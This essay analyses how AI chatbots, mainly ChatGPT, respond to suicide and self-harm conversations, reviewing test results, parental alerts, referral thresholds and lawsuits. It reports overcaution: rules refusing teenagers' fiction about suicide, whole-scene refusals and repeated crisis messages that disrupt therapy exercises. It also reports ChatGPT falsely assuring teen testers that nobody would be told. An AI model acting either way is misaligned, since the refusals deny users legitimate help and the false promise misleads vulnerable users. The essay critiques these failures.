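OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so ordinary users should see fewer failures. An automated grader scored the replies. Clinicians who judged replies to sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a precise compliance rate is less meaningful than it looks.

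OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. By October, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of long conversations. In May 2026, it announced a further 50 percent improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, on a test of gradually emerging risk. The size of that gain is unclear without the starting rate, since a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent.

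### Missed danger in independent tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. It ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after August 18, 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts to see what the launch had changed.

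In the tests run after the launch, ChatGPT failed to point the user to crisis help in over a quarter of the mental health cases that called for it. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Some protections did work, however. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm.

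ChatGPT's parental alerts did worse. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. The prompts triggered two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating.

The figure of two out of 251 doesn't measure the sensitivity of the alerts, because a prompt can warrant a helpline number without justifying a message to a parent, and one alert may cover many prompts in the same conversation. The separate test of more than a dozen newly linked accounts is better evidence. Testers used these accounts to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent account received anything. If the system caught even one in four such conversations, the chance of no alert from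 12 accounts would be about 3 percent.

OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the testing took place before the family controls fully launched and that linking a teenager's account can take several hours because the company has to confirm the parent's identity. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The linking delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but it leaves a gap in protection just after a worried parent has set up the feature.

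Alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which led the institute to suspect that they depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, waiting for a pattern would prevent many false alarms, because one dark conversation on a new account may be a story, curiosity or a test. It would also miss a teenager who is already in crisis when he opens an account.

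Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT assured testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anybody about the conversation. This is a serious fault even if the alerts to parents rarely work, because a teenager who believes the promise and whose parent is then alerted has been misled.

The institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says it has full editorial independence. Its tests used invented teenagers, so they measure how the product responds to a script and can't show how many real teenagers it missed.

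Specialized chatbots haven't done better in the tests collected in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), which Moen wrote for a company with its own app to promote. None of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. In another test, a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in four of 14 invented cases involving suicidal ideation. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 58 percent, but even 58 percent would be poor for a banner that is so easy to show.

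### Fiction, grief and research

Independent testers have paid much less attention to unnecessary crisis referrals than to missed ones. The psychiatrists had not marked 199 of the institute's 450 prompts as needing a crisis resource. ChatGPT's replies to those prompts could show how often it offers one unnecessarily, but the institute's summary gives a rate only for missed referrals.

The best independent evidence on how AI assistants handle harmless text is indirect and comes from the classification studies described earlier. Kalinich and colleagues found that most proprietary models beat clinicians at recognizing suicidal statements, even late in a conversation. But a model that can distinguish suicidal from harmless text when a researcher asks for a label may still give a novelist a helpline number, because its developer has made it cautious.

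OpenAI has made that caution a rule for teenagers. According to the story about its new guidelines, the company would train ChatGPT not to engage with suicide or self-harm when the user is a teenager, even in fictional or creative prompts. A 16-year-old who wants help with Mara's scene may therefore get a refusal even if the model correctly identifies Mara as a fictional character. A better classifier wouldn't prevent this, because the refusal comes from the rule rather than a detection error.

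The rule can also reach adults, because ChatGPT estimates a user's age from behavior and applies the teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain. A 30-year-old novelist may therefore get those settings. If she verifies her age, OpenAI says, her account should update within an hour. ChatGPT can also fail to apply the teenage settings to users who say they are minors. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. Its replies acknowledged this, but over many days the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

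No company result described here gives a separate error rate for bereaved people. A tester could begin to measure it by sending the same despairing sentence in several contexts: as the user's own words, a character's line, a quotation in a research question and part of a memory of a brother who died. The replies should differ. If they didn't, that would suggest the model was responding to the vocabulary rather than to the person.

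### What the companies leave out

OpenAI is more open than most school vendors about the tradeoff between false positives and missed cases, but its announcements and help pages on Trusted Contact and parental controls give no PPV for either feature. They also don't give the number of alerts sent, flags dismissed by reviewers, or users who have a trusted contact. Anthropic's pages give no figure for how often the banner appears or how often it appears to someone who isn't at risk.

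Some of the missing numbers would be easier to produce than others. OpenAI's reviewers already decide whether each flag is serious, so the company could count their decisions without reading anything new. If reviewers dismissed 90 of every 100 flags, outsiders would know that the automated system is a coarse filter and that identifying serious cases depends almost entirely on the reviewers.

The positive predictive value (PPV) of the alerts is harder to measure because someone has to find out how the person was doing. OpenAI could ask parents and contacts a week later whether the alert had been warranted. Many wouldn't answer, some wouldn't know, and some teenagers would deny that anything was wrong. A school counselor's judgment has the same weaknesses, but the Lawrence records were still far more informative than no records.

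Measuring sensitivity would require clinicians to read a random sample of conversations that the system had not flagged, as the makers of Ash did with 600 of theirs. Because ChatGPT's base rate is low, they would have to read a great many to find a few missed cases, and all of these would be private conversations that users never expected a clinician to see. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Regular reports of that kind would be the natural place for such figures, with the number of alerts next to the share that parents confirmed.

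## Where an AI assistant should set its thresholds

An AI assistant can respond to a worrying message by asking a question, showing a helpline number or leaving a dangerous detail out of its answer. Its developer can also arrange to message a friend or parent, or have staff call emergency services. Each response needs its own threshold, equal to the harm the response does divided by the loss it prevents when the user is in danger.

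The table uses the same scale as the invented school district, where the loss is 1,000 units and an awkward talk with a counselor does 1 unit of harm. All the harms and benefits are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for an AI assistant.

| Response | Who bears a false alarm | Can anyone undo it? | Assumed harm | Assumed share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | The user, briefly | Yes, in the next reply | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% |
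| Helpline number, shown once | The user, who may feel brushed off | Mostly | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Leaving out a dangerous detail | Writers and researchers | Yes, by supplying it later | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Message to a chosen contact | The user and the contact | No | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Message to a parent | The teenager, sometimes severely | No | 7 | 15% | 5% |
| Call to emergency services | The user and anyone at home | No | 30 | 10% | 30% |

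### Whether asking about suicide does harm

A low threshold for asking someone about suicide is justified only if asking is almost harmless. Many people fear that it could put the idea into the person's head.

Research gives little support to the fear that asking about suicide does harm. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier pooled eight studies comparing people whom researchers had asked about suicide or self-harm with people they had not asked. They found no statistically significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress, but called for more good randomized trials before the matter is treated as settled. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), which covers 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

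Asking people about suicide may even help a little. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 18 studies and found that suicidal ideation fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. This is a before-and-after change, so some of these people might have felt better anyway.

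*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarizes Gould and colleagues' randomized trial of school screening among teenagers. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal ideation than students who didn't. Among high-risk students, those who answered the questions were less distressed than the control group. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a similar result for repeated screening of children aged 8 to 12.

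Repeated questions are less clearly harmless. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions to 82 adults with suicidal ideation four times a day for three weeks. On average, their mood ratings did not get worse. Afterward, however, 22 percent said the questions had lowered their mood, and 18 percent said the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or more severe symptoms were more likely to report such effects, so the average does not show some of the harm to the people an assistant would have most reason to ask.

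All these people had agreed to take part in research, and everyone in the study by Kivelä and colleagues made a safety plan first. Someone whose work on a novel is interrupted by a chatbot is in a different situation, but 0.05 units still seems a fair guess for one well-timed question. It would be too low for the tenth question in an evening, so an assistant should consider what it has already asked.

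### When a helpline number stops helping

Chatbots now show crisis resources reliably. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7 percent of them.

The simulated user then declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner. They tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so people using those apps may see different behavior.

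It looks wrong for an assistant either to almost never ask about a user's safety or to ask in nearly every reply. After the user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help again. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2 percent included a question about what was stopping them.

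That question matters because so few people call helplines. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. Just over half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call. If one in 50 people in danger calls after seeing the number, and the call averts half the loss, then showing the number averts 1 percent of the loss, the figure in the table.

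As the assistant repeats the number, the benefit shrinks and the harm grows. By the fifth time, showing it might avert only 0.1 percent of the loss and do 0.5 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. It would then make more sense to ask why the user doesn't want to call. She may have had a bad experience, or fear what happens next. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes the design of a Dutch trial to test whether a brief automated message about such barriers leads more people with severe suicidal thoughts to contact the helpline.

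Nobody seems to have measured how repeated helpline messages affect bereaved people, novelists or people who have lived with suicidal thoughts for years. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) offers the nearest evidence, from interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support and with mental health professionals. One user called advice to see a doctor "infantilizing". A disabled user said that suggestions to take a walk outside could cause more distress. A clinician worried that a hopeless person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help and later decided that the advice had been right.

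Crisis messages can also disrupt treatment exercises. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which trauma patients deliberately revisit a memory until it becomes less distressing. The models offered reassurance and inserted crisis resources at points where the therapy requires the patient to stay with the memory. A panel of three language models scored departures from the therapy's rules, not harm to patients. The results still suggest that a bereaved woman who wants to describe the night her brother died could lose something when a helpline message interrupts her.

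When someone has told the assistant that they have had suicidal thoughts most days for ten years, another mention hardly changes the probability of danger. The assistant should consider whether today is different from those other days.

### Withholding a detail or refusing a scene

A short story about a suicide doesn't need working instructions, so most writers lose very little if an assistant leaves them out, and a person in danger might have used them. An assistant that was too cautious can also supply a harmless detail later, but it can't take back a dangerous one. The table's 0.1 percent threshold is low enough that an assistant could withhold such details from everyone without assessing the individual user.

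The benefit of withholding information about suicide methods is uncertain. Restricting access to methods is among the better-supported ways to prevent suicide, but the evidence comes from physical and legal restrictions, and a determined user may find the same information elsewhere. If withholding averts 1 percent of the loss instead of 5 percent, the threshold for withholding rises to 0.5 percent.

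Refusing the whole scene is much harsher than leaving out the detail, though companies sometimes treat the two as the same response. It stops legitimate work and may leave a distressed user feeling rejected. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports that some users felt abandoned when models abruptly ended conversations about suicide. If a refusal does 5 units of harm and prevents no more harm than leaving out the detail, its threshold is 10 percent. Even above that threshold, leaving out the detail is better.

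### Telling someone else

A message to another person is the first response that the assistant can't correct in its next reply. With Trusted Contact, the user is an adult who chose the recipient, which limits the harm, but the friend still learns something the user may have wanted to keep private. At a threshold of 5 percent, the company accepts up to 19 needless messages for each one about a person in danger. No trial shows how much such messages help. OpenAI bases the feature on expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That guidance is a good reason to try the feature, but it doesn't show that an automated message creates social connection.

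A message to a parent, like a school's call home, does much more harm in some families than in others. The table's figure for this harm, about 7 units, is an average that assumes a mistaken message does 5 units of harm in 95 of 100 families and 50 units in the other five, where a parent may be violent or may reject the child. The table also assumes that parents avert more of the loss than a friend does, because they usually live with the teenager and can stay with her through the night. The thresholds for messaging a parent and messaging a friend end up equal, but the right threshold for a teenager in one of the five dangerous homes is 33 percent.

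Calls to emergency services carry the harms of police visits, and a company running a chatbot often doesn't know where the user is or who else lives there, so the table lists an assumed harm of 30 units for its call, compared with 20 for a school's. If a user gives her address and writes that she has begun an attempt, responders might avert half the loss, which lowers the threshold for calling to 6 percent.

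*Beyond the Single Turn* notes that in some cases of imminent risk, US crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send police. One user cited this as a reason not to call. An assistant that recommends a helpline shouldn't promise that the conversation will stay private.

### Asking before anyone else is told

Alongside, a wellness app with a chatbot that US schools buy for students in grades 4 to 12, checks with the student before it alerts the school. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by company staff, describes the procedure. Software screens everything students type. If it detects possible risk, the chatbot says it is concerned that the student is at risk of serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?"

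A student who answers yes chooses what is happening from a list that includes someone else needing help. If she confirms a severe issue, the chatbot gives her a short questionnaire on severity, directs her to a crisis line and helps her write a safety plan. School staff receive an email and a text message at the same time. If a student answers no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

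A hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged students, 100 of them in danger, shows what the question can achieve. If 45 of the 100 say yes, in line with the research on disclosure, and 2 percent of the other 900 do, the school immediately gets 63 alerts, 71 percent of them about students in danger. Clinicians then read the 937 denials. If they alert the school to 60 percent of the remaining students in danger and 10 percent of the others, it gets another 121 alerts. The school receives 184 alerts in total, 78 of them correct, instead of 1,000.

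The procedure misses 22 students whom the school would have heard about if every flag had been sent to it directly. It also delays help for the 33 whom the clinicians catch, because a student who hides that she is in danger may wait up to a day for a response, while one who admits it gets help at once. A denial should therefore lower the estimated probability of danger without ruling it out. If the original message mentioned a suicide attempt that night, a clinician should read it immediately, whatever the student answered.

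Some people deny suicidal thoughts because of how the question is worded. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* explains that every yes-or-no question leans toward one answer. "Not feeling suicidal?" invites a no, and so does the word "any" in "Any suicidal thoughts?" Patients also fear losing their autonomy or being kept in a hospital. Alongside's question leans toward yes, but "serious harm" is a high threshold, and students know that an admission ends confidentiality. Asking a student what she meant by a particular line would make a false denial harder and let her explain if she meant nothing suicidal.

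For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers simulated crises in Alongside and a similar product, Sonar. A person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But Alongside labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal ideation "Risk Level: None". The chatbot's questions can't correct that kind of error, because it asks them only after the software has detected a possible risk.

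Some people will answer a question about suicidal thoughts even from a stranger. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers messaged 12,486 Chinese social media users whose comments a machine learning model had flagged. Of the 1,403 who gave valid answers, 90 percent reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and two thirds had never had any psychological treatment. Only about one in nine of those messaged gave a valid answer, and they were probably more distressed than the rest, so the 90 percent isn't the model's positive predictive value.

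### A novelist's scene that turns personal

An invented conversation shows how the justified response changes from one message to the next. A novelist in her thirties, who has named her sister as her trusted contact, asks an assistant for help with the scene in which her character Mara blows out the lantern. The starting assumption is that one in 1,000 people who use the assistant for fiction is in danger. Each likelihood ratio below is a guess that takes the earlier messages into account.

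| What she writes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger | What the thresholds justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| "'I want to die,' said Mara. Can you make this less melodramatic?" | 2 | 0.2% | Editing the scene, without dangerous detail |
| "She should sound more tired. I know the feeling, I'm awake at three most nights." | 6 | 1.2% | A question, and perhaps a helpline number |
| "Honestly, if I stopped where Mara stops, nobody would notice." | 10 | 11% | A message to her sister, after human review |
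| "I've written to everyone. After tonight my sister can have the desk." | 20 | 71% | Emergency services, if nobody else can reach her |

After the first message, a helpline number would be a false alarm in 499 of 500 such conversations, so the assistant should just edit the dialogue. The novelist's second message is mostly about sleep, but it is about her own life. The assistant can improve Mara's line and then ask whether the novelist herself is having thoughts of suicide. She might reply, "No, we have a new baby and I'm exhausted." If a person in danger is a quarter as likely to write that as someone who is not, the probability that she is in danger falls to 0.3 percent. That is below the threshold for another question, so the assistant can go back to editing the dialogue.

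In the table's version, the novelist says instead that nobody would notice. The assistant should then put the novel aside, give her a helpline number, and ask whether she has a plan and whether anyone is with her. The threshold for messaging her sister is 5 percent, so a reviewer who agrees with the estimate can send the message once the novelist has been notified.

The last message crosses the threshold for emergency services and also gives a time. But the sister may be closer than an ambulance, and if she is already on her way, a police visit would help less and do about as much harm as it would otherwise. If she doesn't answer, staff should call emergency services, provided they can find out where the novelist is.

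The guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Halving the likelihood ratio for the last message still gives 55 percent, so the response wouldn't change. Halving it for the third message gives 6 percent, barely above the threshold, so the response could change. This is one reason to ask another question before telling anyone else.

### Lawsuits, laws and the price of a false alarm

Companies weigh more than the user's interests when they set thresholds. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

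In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reports, seven more suits were filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, accusing ChatGPT of driving people to suicide and harmful delusions. Kentucky later sued Character.AI, the first state action of its kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), which adds that some companies had already begun changing their practices to prepare for investigations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Less than two weeks later, PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed the company. On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had assisted suicide or failed to discourage it,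 according to Tech Policy Press.

Legislators have focused on referrals. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to help. How far either law applies to general assistants depends on how it defines a companion.

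A company can meet these duties by setting a very low threshold for showing a helpline number. California's annual count will include every novelist and history student who saw one, and a high total could look like diligence. Neither law specifies what a chatbot should do after the user declines, and Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots almost always made the referral but varied widely in what they did next. The audit can't show that the laws caused this pattern, but a company that built its product around them would have little reason to improve how its chatbot responds after the referral.

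False alarms carry little legal risk by comparison. A user who sees an unnecessary banner has suffered no harm that a court would recognize. Someone whose private thoughts reached the wrong relative has a stronger grievance, but she may have agreed to the alerts, and the harm would be hard to prove. The main pressure against false alarms is commercial, since irritated users can switch to another assistant. This gives companies a reason to limit banners, which everyone notices, but hardly any reason to limit messages to parents, which are rare.

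### How early to involve other people

The allegations in *Raine* make the strongest case for earlier intervention. If they are accurate, OpenAI had hundreds of warnings about a minor that his parents never received. A classifier's score isn't a probability, but 377 flags on one account would surely put the danger above 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, 19 of every 20 messages to parents would be needless, but most parents would accept those to receive the one that mattered. OpenAI's defense partly strengthens this case, because if ChatGPT had already recommended help 100 times, another recommendation was unlikely to work and the company needed a different response.

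Privacy and disability advocates can answer that many people confide in an assistant because it can't have them committed. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, a third of respondents had turned to AI because they feared other people's judgment. Like students who know the school is watching, some people in danger will stop writing about it if they expect an alert. The disabled user who objected to being told to go for a walk said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". A mistaken police visit could also end the only conversation she can manage on a bad day. This is a strong argument for consent and against routine calls to the police, but a weaker one against the assistant asking a single question, which reveals nothing to anybody.

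Clinicians would mostly keep asking questions. One professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* described raising her level of concern step by step as a patient reports a plan, the means to carry it out and an earlier attempt. The professionals in that study generally supported referrals too, because they considered chatbots too unpredictable to handle a crisis alone. The 16 experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to connect users with other people.

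Staying engaged also risks making the assistant the user's only source of help. In the audit, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest also most often presented themselves as the user's support. If a user says "you're the only one I can actually talk to," the assistant should take her seriously and, at some point in the same conversation, ask who else she used to talk to.

### Teenagers and adults

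An adult can decide in advance who should be told if she is in crisis, and a company should respect her choice if she names nobody. Her assistant can still ask questions, offer a helpline and withhold dangerous details. Without a contact, the company can only alert emergency services. As with the rule suggested for school districts, a score above the table's 30 percent should not be enough to do that unless her own words also point to an attempt within hours. Some adults will die under this policy who would have lived if the company had phoned their family.

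Alerting a parent is a reasonable default when the user is a teenager, because she has less experience of crises passing and a parent is often nearby. But the setup should let her name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, who receives the alert instead if she has written that she is afraid at home. The assistant should also tell her what the alert will say before sending it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

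The evidence that asking about suicide is safe is at least as good for teenagers as for adults, so OpenAI's announced rule against helping teenagers with fiction about suicide is hard to defend. If ChatGPT refuses to help a 16-year-old with Mara's scene, she never writes the second message, about being awake at three, and nobody asks her about it.
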